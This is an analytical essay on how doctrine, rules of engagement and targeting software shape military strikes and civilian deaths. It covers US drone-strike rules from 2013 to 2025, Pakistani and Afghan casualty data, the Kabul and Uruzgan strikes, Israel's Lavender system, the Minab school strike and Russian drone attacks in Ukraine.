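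Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, describe the commander's role as changing from coach to chess player. They point out that Western forces officially teach mission command while buying systems that let distant headquarters control a battle in detail. Tisserand, despite his favourable findings, also warned that networks could "empower micromanagers". But he found little micromanagement among commanders in Iraq. He writes that they mostly used their new links to talk to one another and give broad orders.

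Senior officers micromanaged their subordinates before military networks existed. In *Command in War* (1985), the historian Martin van Creveld described American company commanders in Vietnam fighting on the ground while their battalion commander circled above in a helicopter and the brigade commander circled higher up. The helicopters had radios but no shared database, so command culture probably explains much of the urge to interfere. Technology determines how far away the interfering officer can be.

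Interference by senior commanders can also save lives. A general who is not under fire may have lawyers and several sources of intelligence to consult, while a young officer under fire has a radio and badly wants the firing to stop. For a planned strike on a house, where an hour's delay does little harm, a senior commander may well decide more carefully. In a tank battle at night, that decision would usually come too late. None of the studies of Link 16 or Iraq measured whether moving decisions up or down the hierarchy changed the number of civilians killed, so the case for mission command rests mostly on speed and initiative.

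### Mattis overrules a concept

Effects-based operations were a related idea from the same years. Planners would start from the effect they wanted, such as an enemy government giving in, and work backwards to the actions likely to produce it. To do this, they tried to model the enemy's leaders, army, economy and society as one connected system. US Joint Forces Command, which was responsible for joint training and experiments, promoted the idea and developed a method called operational net assessment to supply the knowledge it required.

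The command tested the approach in Millennium Challenge, a 2002 exercise that involved more than 13,500 people and cost about $250 million, according to General Richard Myers in Joint Force Quarterly (2004). Myers, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the exercise valuable. But Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general who played the enemy, sent messages by motorcycle courier so that the Americans could not intercept them. He sank 16 of their ships in a surprise attack, and the organisers then put the ships back in the game.

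James Mattis, another Marine general, took over Joint Forces Command in 2007. In a memorandum of 14 August 2008 he ordered it to stop using, sponsoring or exporting effects-based operations and related methods. He argued that they assumed more predictability and knowledge of the enemy than anyone could achieve, encouraged headquarters to micromanage, and put staffs rather than commanders in charge. He also thought they had contributed to Israel's poor performance in Lebanon in 2006. He wanted officers to return to clear statements of intent and to let subordinates use their initiative.

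Mattis did accept that the methods could work for targets such as power grids, where planners can predict and measure the results fairly well. Air Force officers replied in military journals that he had misrepresented effects-based planning and that it had already proved itself in combat. His order covered only his own command, and the Air Force went on teaching an effects-based approach.

The episode is still a good example of a commander defeating a technical concept with a memorandum. He could do so because the concept existed mainly in courses, manuals and the vocabulary of staff officers.

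### Delta and Maven

The software in the networks of the 2020s contains much more of this thinking. Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew to help soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them. According to CSIS's Bondar and Mande, its developers then added features as units needed them, including tools to keep drones out of each other's path, tell friend from foe, send secure messages and analyse live video with AI. Delta now combines reports from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians who write to a chatbot. Ukraine needs a system like this because its forces use about 400 types of drone.

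The American equivalent, the Maven Smart System, came from the top. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and it now combines intelligence and helps staffs choose targets. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a programme of record, giving it a settled place in the Pentagon's budget. It is meant to be the core of a plan to connect all the services' sensors and weapons, but the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines are each building their own version of that plan on top of Maven or beside it. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators that Delta, by contrast, joins every drone, sensor and weapon in "one single network".

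Bondar and Mande think Delta succeeded because its makers gave soldiers what they needed instead of giving commanders the means to micromanage. Russia seems to have learned the same lesson, since it has shelved its twenty-year-old grand design in favour of tools that front-line drone units asked for. This fits what happened in Iraq, where the network served headquarters best. But generals can still use a system built from the bottom up for top-down control, since live video that helps a drone pilot also lets a distant headquarters watch the pilot's every move. The comparison of Delta and Maven is mainly about how well the software connects things, so it doesn't show whether units with Delta hit fewer wrong targets than units with Maven.

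Bondar and Mande argue that the lethal decision is now made by the software that directs the weapons rather than by "the thing that flies", so they want the official definition to include such software. They reason that a drone which attacks whatever the network assigns to it has not selected anything. If software combines the sensor reports, picks the target and chooses the drone, it has done most of what the Pentagon's directive means by selecting and engaging.

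This slightly overstates the present situation. They themselves report that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a small piloted drone takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack, and they expect software to select and engage targets without an operator "soon". Software can already determine which targets a commander considers. An officer who approves or rejects each of twenty proposals still has a real decision to make, but is unlikely to think about the twenty-first target, which the software ranked too low to display.

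### When doctrine is in the code

Suppose the software has one drone to assign and two targets within range. Staff officers have given an air-defence launcher a value of 10 and a supply truck a value of 3. The drone has a 40% chance of hitting the launcher, which is well hidden, and a 90% chance of hitting the truck. If the software multiplies value by probability, the launcher scores 4 and the truck 2.7, so the drone goes to the launcher. If someone raises the truck's value to 5, the truck scores 4.5 and becomes the target. Nobody has changed the drone or the rules of engagement, but more drones along the front will now go after trucks, which are easier to confuse with civilian vehicles than launchers.

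Alberts, Garstka and Stein observed in 1999 that commanders limit which weapons may attack which targets to reduce fratricide, even though this means destroying fewer targets. They hoped better information would let forces loosen these limits safely. In software that maximises a score, such a limit only lowers the score unless someone has entered it as a condition the software may not break.

A table of target values resembles doctrine in that it applies one belief about what works in war across a whole force. But a force also teaches its doctrine to its officers. Under American manuals, guidance is authoritative, but commanders are to depart from it when exceptional circumstances require, which they can do only if they know the guidance. So if a force has approved the table, teaches it and lets commanders change it, the table is doctrine, much like an Aegis doctrine statement that a captain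 has signed. If a contractor's engineer picked the numbers and no officer has seen them, the table is a design constraint, even if the contractor calls it doctrine.

Machine learning makes this harder to sort out. A model might learn to rank targets from thousands of strikes that officers approved. It would reproduce what those officers did rather than what their manuals taught, so its rankings would be closer to command culture than to doctrine. If overworked staffs had approved too many strikes on trucks during one month, the model could keep proposing trucks as targets long after those officers had moved to other jobs.

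Bondar and Mande recommend that the military own this software, use it in training from the start, and systematically study its performance after missions, which would help officers learn what it contains. They also want the military to define a simple problem and let industry solve it, in which case companies would probably write many of the rules about which target matters most. A future Mattis who disagreed with those rules would first have to discover that they existed and then need engineers to remove them, but the engineers could send the correction to every unit overnight.

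## Did changing the rules change what drones did?

Mattis's memorandum ending effects-based operations changed only what staff officers taught and wrote. American presidents have used similar documents to change when the country kills people with drones. Crews flew much the same aircraft before and after each change, mainly the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, so the changes come close to a natural experiment.

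A pilot and a sensor operator, often at a base in Nevada, fly each aircraft by satellite link, aim its laser and fire its missiles. The drones' record can therefore show how much rules affect the use of a weapon that people control, but not whether rules would have the same effect on a weapon that selects its own targets.

*Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) describes what happens before a strike. Analysts study a possible target, an intelligence officer passes their assessment to a commander, and the drone's crew adds what it has observed. Software estimates how much damage the missile would do around the target. A lawyer then compares the plan with the rules of engagement and with a cutoff for expected civilian deaths, which officials can raise or lower. Finally, somebody approves or refuses the strike.

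### Signature strikes and the 2013 guidance

Under George W. Bush and in Barack Obama's first years as president, the CIA carried out many "signature strikes" in Pakistan's tribal areas, attacking unidentified people because they behaved like fighters. According to Raman and colleagues, young men doing jumping jacks at what looked like a training camp could be enough to prompt a strike. Officials needed only "reasonable certainty" in judging the risk to civilians.

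The CIA's director could approve most strikes in Pakistan. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that Obama personally approved every strike in Yemen and Somalia, but only the riskier ones in Pakistan, about a third of the total.

In March 2011 a drone fired two missiles at a meeting in Datta Khel, in north-west Pakistan, killing about 40 people. War on the Rocks describes the meeting as a jirga, a gathering of elders. Pakistani officials said the men had met to settle a dispute over a mine. American officials maintained that they were militants, whose meetings look the same from the air.

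Two years later, the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) set out Obama's written rules. They applied outside "areas of active hostilities", so they did not cover the war in Afghanistan. They required near certainty that the target was present and that no noncombatant would be hurt, but gave no percentage for near certainty. Capture also had to be infeasible, and the target had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans.

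Once the President had approved an operational plan, an agency that wanted to kill a named person had to get its proposal past its own lawyers, the National Counterterrorism Center and the deputy heads of several departments. If the heads of those departments all agreed, the head of the agency could approve the killing after informing the President. If they disagreed, or if the target was American, the President decided.

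These rules restricted signature strikes without banning them. A separate section covers targets other than known individuals, such as car bombs and explosives stores. The agency can nominate these targets through its own process once the President has approved the plan. The Intercept (2016) pointed out that such a target could also be a group of people behaving suspiciously. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2015 that Obama had secretly exempted the CIA's campaign in Pakistan from the imminent-threat requirement.

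### Looser, tighter and looser again

Donald Trump replaced these procedures in 2017. The White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) let an agency propose "operating principles" for a whole campaign, including how far down the hierarchy officials could delegate approval of each attack. The President still had to approve a campaign against a new group. After that, senior officials did not have to approve individual attacks, according to press reports cited by Human Rights Watch (2017). The required certainty that the target was present reportedly fell from "near" to "reasonable", though the government redacted that standard in the released text.

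The 2017 rules kept the requirement of near certainty that noncombatants would not be harmed, but they allowed variations, and officials used them. According to Gulf News, Joe Biden's administration reviewed the country-by-country rules and found that they often required near certainty only for women and children, and reasonable certainty for adult men. The reporter Charlie Savage summarised the review as finding the policy "stricter on paper than in practice". Comparing only the main documents of 2013 and 2017 would not reveal this difference.

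US Africa Command's strikes in Somalia rose from about 14 in 2016 to 35 in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. Biden suspended the 2017 rules on his first day in office and required White House approval for strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. The United States then carried out no strikes in Somalia for six months. But Trump had just withdrawn most American troops from the country, so there were also fewer to defend.

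Biden's permanent rules followed in October 2022. Under the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, the President personally approved each named target. A strike on anyone else needed a "variance", which the President could grant case by case or in advance as part of a country plan. The rules again required near certainty that a strike would not harm noncombatants, and this standard applied to all noncombatants unless a variance changed it.

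These rules lasted little more than two years. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) records that Trump rescinded them on 30 January 2025 and brought back those of 2017. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that in February Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a directive giving commanders more freedom to order strikes and widening the range of people they could target. An official told Air Force Times (2025) that military leaders had found the previous White House too involved and too slow when a target might soon move. The think tank New America counted more than 100 American strikes in Somalia in 2025, up from about ten in 2024.

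### Strikes on boats

Since September 2025 the US military has also attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accuses of carrying drugs. Drones reportedly carried out some of these strikes and crewed aircraft others. The Coast Guard had usually stopped such boats and arrested their crews. The White House justifies the strikes by citing the President's constitutional powers and self-defence against trafficking groups that it has designated as terrorist organisations.

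This change happened because the government added a new category of people to the list of targets. The aircraft could already hit a boat without a new sensor or missile. A near-certainty rule would not have helped the boats' crews much, because it protects noncombatants and the administration calls these men "narco-terrorists".

Hegseth approved the first strikes himself. "I'm going to be the one to make the call," he recalled deciding, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Justin McIntosh explains in ChinaTalk's *Second Breakfast* that this role, known as target engagement authority, usually belongs to a task force commander or someone the commander designates.

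Michigan Public (2025) reported that Hegseth watched the first attack live on 2 September 2025 and then left for another meeting. Two men survived, and Admiral Frank Bradley ordered further strikes, which killed them and sank the boat. Hegseth later defended the decision and said that Bradley had complete authority to make it. Two officials quoted in The Nightly's *Hegseth ordered a lethal attack but not the killing of survivors* said the written order contained no instructions about survivors. Bradley told lawmakers that nobody had ordered him to kill everyone aboard, according to Bloomberg Government's *Admiral Denies ‘Kill All’ Order in Boat Strike, Lawmakers Say* (2025).

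The order may not have addressed survivors, but the Pentagon's law-of-war manual gives firing on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order. Turse (2025) reported in *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* that Bradley asked a senior military lawyer for advice before the second attack. Officials argued that the wreck and its supposed cargo were still lawful targets. So even with a strict rule and a legal review in place, the outcome depended on whether the commander saw two shipwrecked men or a boat that still needed sinking.

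*US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026) reports that the campaign had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels by 1 December 2026. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) cites an Associated Press count of 246 deaths. The totals are close, probably because the military announces its strikes. The identities of the dead are much less certain, since Southern Command gave no names or nationalities for the six people it killed on 30 November. *UN report says drug boat strikes are war crimes* (Campbell, 2026) reports that a UN expert said the strikes may be war crimes, while Hegseth calls them lawful.

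### Civilian deaths in Pakistan

Raman and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the near-certainty rule in Pakistan. They used the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's record of strikes and deaths, taking the midpoint wherever it gave a range. Their method, regression discontinuity in time, fits one trend line to the months before a change and another to the months after. The gap between the lines at the moment of the change is the estimated effect.

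They estimated a drop of about 12 civilian deaths a month, or about two per strike. But they placed the change in July 2011, almost two years before Obama announced the rule, partly because former officials told them that near certainty was already in use by then, and partly because a statistical search of the casualty figures found a break in that month. The second reason is circular, because researchers who look for the month in which deaths fell most sharply and then test for a fall in that month will probably find one.

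Some independent evidence supports the earlier date. In November 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had recently tightened the drone rules for Pakistan and given the State Department more say over strikes. But those changes were meant mostly to protect relations with Pakistan, so they may have reduced civilian deaths for reasons other than a new standard of certainty.

The statistical evidence for the headline figure is also weaker than it first appears. Under the most cautious error calculation, a gap this large would appear about 7% of the time even if nothing had changed. When Raman and colleagues used a longer window of four years on each side, the estimate shrank to between eight and ten deaths a month, and the same calculation gave 14% instead of 7%. They found no sudden change when they analysed strikes one by one.

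Their totals still show a large decline, and we can divide it into two parts, because

civilian deaths per month = strikes per month × civilian deaths per strike

Before July 2011 there were 5.2 strikes a month and 2.3 civilian deaths per strike, or about 12 deaths a month. Afterwards there were 3.2 strikes a month and 0.5 deaths per strike, or about 1.7 deaths a month. If only the number of strikes had fallen, about seven civilians a month would still have died, so most of the decline came from the drop in deaths per strike.

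In the same data, much of the improvement came before the 2013 rule was published. Civilian deaths per strike were about 2.3 until July 2011, 0.8 from then until May 2013, and 0.1 after that. The rule may have extended an improvement that was well under way, or it may only have recorded what crews already did.

Better equipment could also explain part of the decline. War on the Rocks notes that in these years the United States bought more capable drones, hired more analysts and linguists, and trained more operators. Raman and colleagues reply that better technology does not protect civilians if the rules still allow them to be killed. This is reasonable, but it suggests that the rule and the technology worked together, much as thermal sights and Iraqi mistakes did at 73 Easting, and their method cannot separate the two. The targets had also changed. As Raman and colleagues acknowledge, the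 CIA had already killed many of the most dangerous men, and because the remaining targets were less urgent, crews could wait for a clear shot. Their estimate that the standard saved 320 lives assumes that without it, later strikes would have been as deadly as earlier ones.

The death counts are disputed as well. Owen Bennett-Jones, using the Bureau's figures, gives 416 to 953 civilian deaths from the 371 strikes before Obama's speech, and zero to six from the 42 after it. The earlier range is so wide because few reporters could reach the tribal areas. The US government reported 64 to 116 noncombatant deaths from 473 strikes in all countries outside war zones from 2009 to 2015. According to the *New York Times*, officials counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless later intelligence proved otherwise. A Center for Naval Analyses report also concluded that the available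 data pointed to more civilian casualties than officials had stated. If the Bureau's counts were wrong by the same proportion in both periods, civilian deaths still fell, but by a different number.

### Two changes of rules in Afghanistan

Afghanistan provides a test of both tightening and loosening the rules, although most of the aircraft there had pilots aboard. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force, issued a tactical directive that restricted air attacks on houses, with exceptions such as self-defence. The United Nations counted 552 civilian deaths from airstrikes in 2008, 359 in 2009 and 171 in 2010. The number of American troops roughly tripled over the same period, so a shrinking war cannot explain the decline. But the additional soldiers may have helped aircrews to identify targets, and an earlier commander had already begun tightening the rules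 in 2008.

Researchers disagree about whether the directive increased American casualties. Larry Lewis, an analyst who reviewed civilian casualties for the US military, found that harm to civilians fell with no apparent rise in friendly casualties. Raman and colleagues, citing research by Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro, write that McChrystal's plan to reward "courageous restraint" failed because it saved civilians but led to more American casualties. Troop deaths rose in 2010, but far more troops were fighting in Taliban strongholds, so the raw figures can't show whether the directive contributed to the rise.

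Restraint may also have protected soldiers in the longer run. A 2010 study by Luke Condra, Felter, Shapiro and Radha Iyengar found that after an average incident, in which NATO forces caused two civilian casualties, insurgents made about six more attacks in that district over the next six weeks. This gave McChrystal a military reason to enforce his directive. The CIA may have felt that reason less strongly in Pakistan because it had no large force on the ground there.

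In 2017 Mattis, by then defense secretary, dropped a requirement that Taliban fighters be near American or Afghan troops before aircraft could attack them. Neta Crawford, who studies the costs of war, reported in 2020 that civilian deaths from American and allied airstrikes rose by 330% between 2016 and 2019. She linked the increase to the looser rules and the heavier bombing that came with them.

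Dividing the Afghan figures the same way as the Pakistani ones gives a different result. The figures for deaths come from the UN, and those for weapons released come from the US Air Force.

| | 2016 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons released | 1,337 | 7,423 | 5.6 times |
| Civilian deaths from international airstrikes | 127 | 546 | 4.3 times |
| Civilian deaths per 100 weapons | 9.5 | 7.4 | Down 23% |

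Each weapon killed slightly fewer civilians on average in 2019 than in 2016, so these figures don't show that crews became careless. More civilians died because aircraft attacked much more often. Attacks increased partly because the rule allowed strikes on Taliban fighters who had previously been off limits, and partly because the administration wanted to force the Taliban to negotiate. After the two sides signed an agreement in February 2020, the United States carried out fewer airstrikes, and fewer people died in them.

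### Drones and jets under the same command

Lewis compared drones with crewed aircraft in the same war, using classified data on airstrikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. The study found that a drone strike was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as a strike by a crewed aircraft. The result surprised many people, because a drone can watch a target for hours before it fires and its crew is in no danger.

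Lewis and Sarah Holewinski, who then ran an organisation for civilian victims of war, suspected that this difference came from training, although on its face it is evidence that the machine mattered more than the rules. Fighter pilots had learned how to avoid harming civilians under the directive, and drone crews had received less of that instruction. If they are right, the difference came from how the services prepared the crews, and better training could have reduced it without changing the aircraft.

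Another possible explanation is that commanders gave drones the harder cases, such as men moving among their families, and sent jets to help soldiers who were under fire and could describe the enemy. Outsiders cannot test this because the published summary does not say how many strikes each group carried out or what they were aiming at. The ratio also covers a single year, so a few bad drone strikes could have changed it substantially.

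### Uruzgan, February 2010

McChrystal's directive had been in force for seven months when, on 21 February 2010, American helicopters in Uruzgan province attacked three vehicles carrying Afghan families and other travellers. Military investigators found that as many as 23 people had died, and village elders also put the number at 23.

A Predator crew in Nevada had followed the vehicles since before dawn, while an American special forces team operated near a village several miles away. Image analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and typed their observations to the crew. They reported seeing children, but the crew disagreed. "I really doubt that children call," the sensor operator said, according to a transcript that the *Los Angeles Times* published. The screeners then reported an adolescent, and the crew discussed how a teenager with a gun could be dangerous.

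By the time the information reached the special forces commander on the ground, he understood that the convoy consisted of military-age men who were moving to attack his team. He asked the helicopters to strike, although the vehicles were by then driving away from his soldiers. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the Predator crew had ignored or played down evidence that the convoy was harmless. He also criticised command posts for failing to analyse the information they received.

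The directive did little good here because it restricted attacks on houses but left soldiers free to defend themselves. Once the commander believed that an attack was coming, the restriction no longer constrained him. The video was too blurred to easily tell a child from a small adult or a rifle from a stick, and a sharper camera might have settled the disagreement. But the blur can't fully explain the crew's error, because the screeners saw the same video and described children. The crew seems to have been looking for reasons to attack, and nobody was assigned to look for evidence against attacking.

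### Kabul, August 2021

Eleven years later, crews had better cameras and more time. On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, and American forces received intelligence warnings of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. Three days later as many as six Reapers followed a white Corolla for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He made several stops with colleagues, and they loaded containers of water that the people watching took for explosives. When he parked in the courtyard of his home, a Reaper fired one missile, killing him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

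The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Mark Milley, called it a "righteous strike". Military documents that the *New York Times* obtained in 2023 show that analysts suspected within minutes of the strike that civilians had died. The Pentagon admitted the mistake only on 17 September, after reporters traced Ahmadi's movements that day.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. People who expected a bomber interpreted each stop and container as part of a bombing. Said found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the missile hit, but only to someone looking for one. CNN reported that the CIA also warned of civilians, possibly including children, but the missile was already in flight.

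Biden's interim rules didn't apply to the strike because they exempted Afghanistan as a war zone, and commanders treated the strike as self-defence. In an article for Brookings, Raman and colleagues offered Obama's standard as a guide to preventing such deaths. Lushenko argued elsewhere that the military should extend it to declared war zones, and wrote that there was no trade-off between protecting civilians and protecting soldiers. Their research doesn't establish that, since it measured deaths in Pakistan, where no American soldiers depended on drones for protection.

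A near-certainty rule also probably would not have saved Ahmadi's family. It might have made commanders wait, or sent the decision to someone less worried about the airport. But the people watching the car were already confident, and requiring more confidence stops a strike only if the people involved can notice their own doubt. In January 2015, with the 2013 rules in force, a CIA drone struck a compound on the border between Pakistan and Afghanistan after hundreds of hours of surveillance. The strike killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. Obama said that officials had believed no civilians were there.

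Said recommended having a team in the room whose job is to question what everyone else thinks they are seeing. The required level of certainty would stay the same, but it would be harder to reach by mistake. The screeners in Florida had partly done this job in 2010, but the crew could overrule them in a chat window, and the commander who asked for the strike couldn't see the screeners' messages.

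## Do commanders still decide when software proposes the targets?

In Kabul, a large team watched one car for eight hours and still misjudged it. In the wars of the 2020s, officers have often had much less time for each target because software can propose hundreds in a day. The Israeli and American systems described here are targeting software, which gathers data and proposes or ranks targets but doesn't fire anything. Officially, a person approves every strike. In Ukraine, some of the software is in the drones themselves.

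### Lavender and the Gospel

Most public knowledge of Israel's targeting software in Gaza comes from one journalist, Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for the sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. Fortune (2024), Longreads (2024) and Nordot relayed his findings, but their reports are not independent confirmation.

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) described a system that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Engineers trained it on data about known members to find people with similar traits, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At one point the system had marked as many as 37,000 people.

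Unlike the threshold, which was an adjustable setting, the training data was built into the system's design. One source said the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers among the training examples. An officer reviewing a name could not undo that choice and might not have known about it.

A second system, the Gospel, proposed buildings as targets. The Conversation cites a report that it did so "almost automatically". Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that software had produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war. A third system, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked person came home, where family members were often present.

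The Israeli military published a response to Abraham's claims in April 2024, and had described the Gospel on its website the year before.

| Subject | What Abraham's sources said | What the Israeli military said |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | AI that marks suspected militants; officers treated its output "as if it were a human decision" | A database for cross-referencing intelligence, and not a list of people cleared for attack; the military uses no AI to predict who is a terrorist |
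| Error rate | About 10% of those marked, from a check of several hundred names | No figure, since it denies making such predictions |
| Review | About 20 seconds a name, mainly to check that the target was male | Analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful |
| Civilian deaths allowed for a junior militant | None before 7 October 2023; 15 or 20 in the first weeks afterwards | Officers assess each strike individually and do not attack if the expected harm is excessive |
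| Civilian deaths allowed for a senior commander | Sometimes more than 100 | The same |
| The Gospel | Proposes buildings almost automatically | Makes recommendations, which should match what a human analyst finds |

The Israeli military has denied that it predicts who is a militant. This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 public lecture in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described ranking people by their resemblance to known militants. But the speaker did not name Lavender, so the military could be defining its database narrowly.

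There is better evidence for the limits on civilian deaths. The *New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the afternoon of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking Israeli officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike. In earlier Gaza wars, it reported, officers could sometimes risk up to five, and rarely ten or more. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack but said they remained lawful.

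If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender had marked about 3,700 people by mistake. This would be a false-alarm rate of less than 0.2% among Gaza's roughly 2.2 million people, another example of the base-rate effect. The 10% also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. If they used the developers' loose definition of an operative, the true error rate was higher.

A 20-second check of the target's sex would have caught few of these errors, because it catches women whom the system marked by mistake but none of the wrongly marked men. At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

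The limit on civilian deaths probably mattered even more than the error rate. Suppose officers order 100 strikes on the homes of junior militants, ten of the men are misidentified, and the rule allows 15 civilian deaths per strike. That permits up to 1,500 bystander deaths. A perfect classifier would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and lower the maximum to 1,350. The reported pre-war rule would lower it to zero with no change to the software. These figures are maximums, and the average strike may have killed far fewer people. Still, this is some of the strongest evidence that command decisions can matter more than the quality of the software.

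But the rule also depended on software. Abraham's sources said officers often estimated how many people were in a house by taking its usual number of residents and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have fled. If half the neighbourhood had left, a house that normally held 28 people counted as 14, which was under a limit of 15. If that family had stayed, the strike could kill almost twice as many people as the rule allowed.

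Without the software, commanders might also have had no list of 37,000 people to apply the rule to. Before the war, according to Abraham, officers researched each human target at length and usually reserved the category for senior militant commanders. Commanders decided to bomb junior militants at home, and Lavender made it practical to target thousands of them this way.

### The school at Minab

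On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US–Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission found that the United States had hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A criminal court would apply a higher standard of proof.

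The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. In March the *New York Times* reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported. In June President Trump said "I don't think it was us", according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026).

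An officer from outside Central Command submitted an investigation report in April, but the Pentagon had still not published it by 23 October. Cohen reported for CNN in July, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that commanders never ordered the in-depth intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace that review.

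Satellite images show that the school stands on a block that also contains buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which Just Security describes as a lawful target. The school was once part of the naval base. But it had its own walls and entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a reprint of a *Washington Post* investigation. The school's separation from the base had therefore been visible in satellite images for about ten years.

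Almost all the explanations of why nobody acted on this come from unnamed officials, who mostly agree that the data was out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of possible targets, each with a number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. Bloomberg's sources said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Decoder, summarising a later Bloomberg report, writes that an analyst recorded in 2019 that the site was a school, but in a tool not connected to the target database.

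The software's role is more disputed. The *Post* reported that the Pentagon's Maven Smart System suggested targets for the campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Bloomberg's sources said that the school was among the sites Maven recommended for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. But a former senior defence official told the *Post* that the site had probably been on a target list anyway, because the United States had been planning for a war with Iran for decades.

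Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, goes further, arguing that AI would probably have avoided the mistake. Human analysts had missed the new walls, and an internet search or even a scan of Iranian business listings would have turned up the school. These accounts are mostly compatible. People entered the label or failed to correct it, and the software used it. Software that compares satellite images might have found the error, but only if someone had used it to check a site that everybody thought they understood.

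A better image classifier might not have helped at Minab, because the reported error came from a database rather than from misreading a picture. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, but those figures are old.

CNN's sources made the most serious allegation against the commanders. They said that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, and did so for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. If this is true, people overruled warnings that the software displayed.

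Looser rules of engagement probably did not cause the strike, although Defense Secretary Hegseth criticised "stupid rules of engagement" at a press conference early in the war, according to The Public's Radio. Military experts told Albergotti that officials would have removed the site from the list if anyone had identified it as a school. Hegseth's staffing decisions may have mattered more. He had sharply cut back the Pentagon office that helps prevent accidental attacks on civilians, and Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site. It is unclear whether they would have discovered the school.

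By September the military had made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World, again citing Bloomberg. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still cannot correct the official databases. Central Command tightened its procedures for rechecking targets at the same time, so if mistakes become rarer, outsiders won't know whether the software or the procedures were responsible. If commanders did bypass the earlier warnings, adding more will help only if someone has to resolve them before a strike.

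### Small drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine allows a closer comparison between forces because both sides fly similar drones. According to CSIS, drones conduct about 80% of strike missions on each side. Many are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into the target while watching live video, or small quadcopters that drop grenades. Both armies build or adapt them largely from commercial parts.

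In May 2025 the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported on Russian drone attacks in and around Kherson, a city within easy drone range of Russian positions across the Dnipro. Russian crews had attacked people walking, cycling, driving and waiting for buses, and had hit ambulances. The commission concluded that the crews could see whom they were attacking, because the drones sent back live video. It found that the attacks had killed almost 150 civilians since July 2024 and amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. By October 2025 it had found the same pattern along more than 300 kilometres of the front and counted over 200 dead. Russia denies targeting civilians.

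A person chose each target in these attacks and had a camera good enough to show what it was, so faulty sensors or unreliable AI can't explain them. The commission found the same methods over a wide area and for many months, which points more to organised conduct than to a few rogue pilots. Requiring a person to approve each attack does not protect civilians if that person is trying to hit them.

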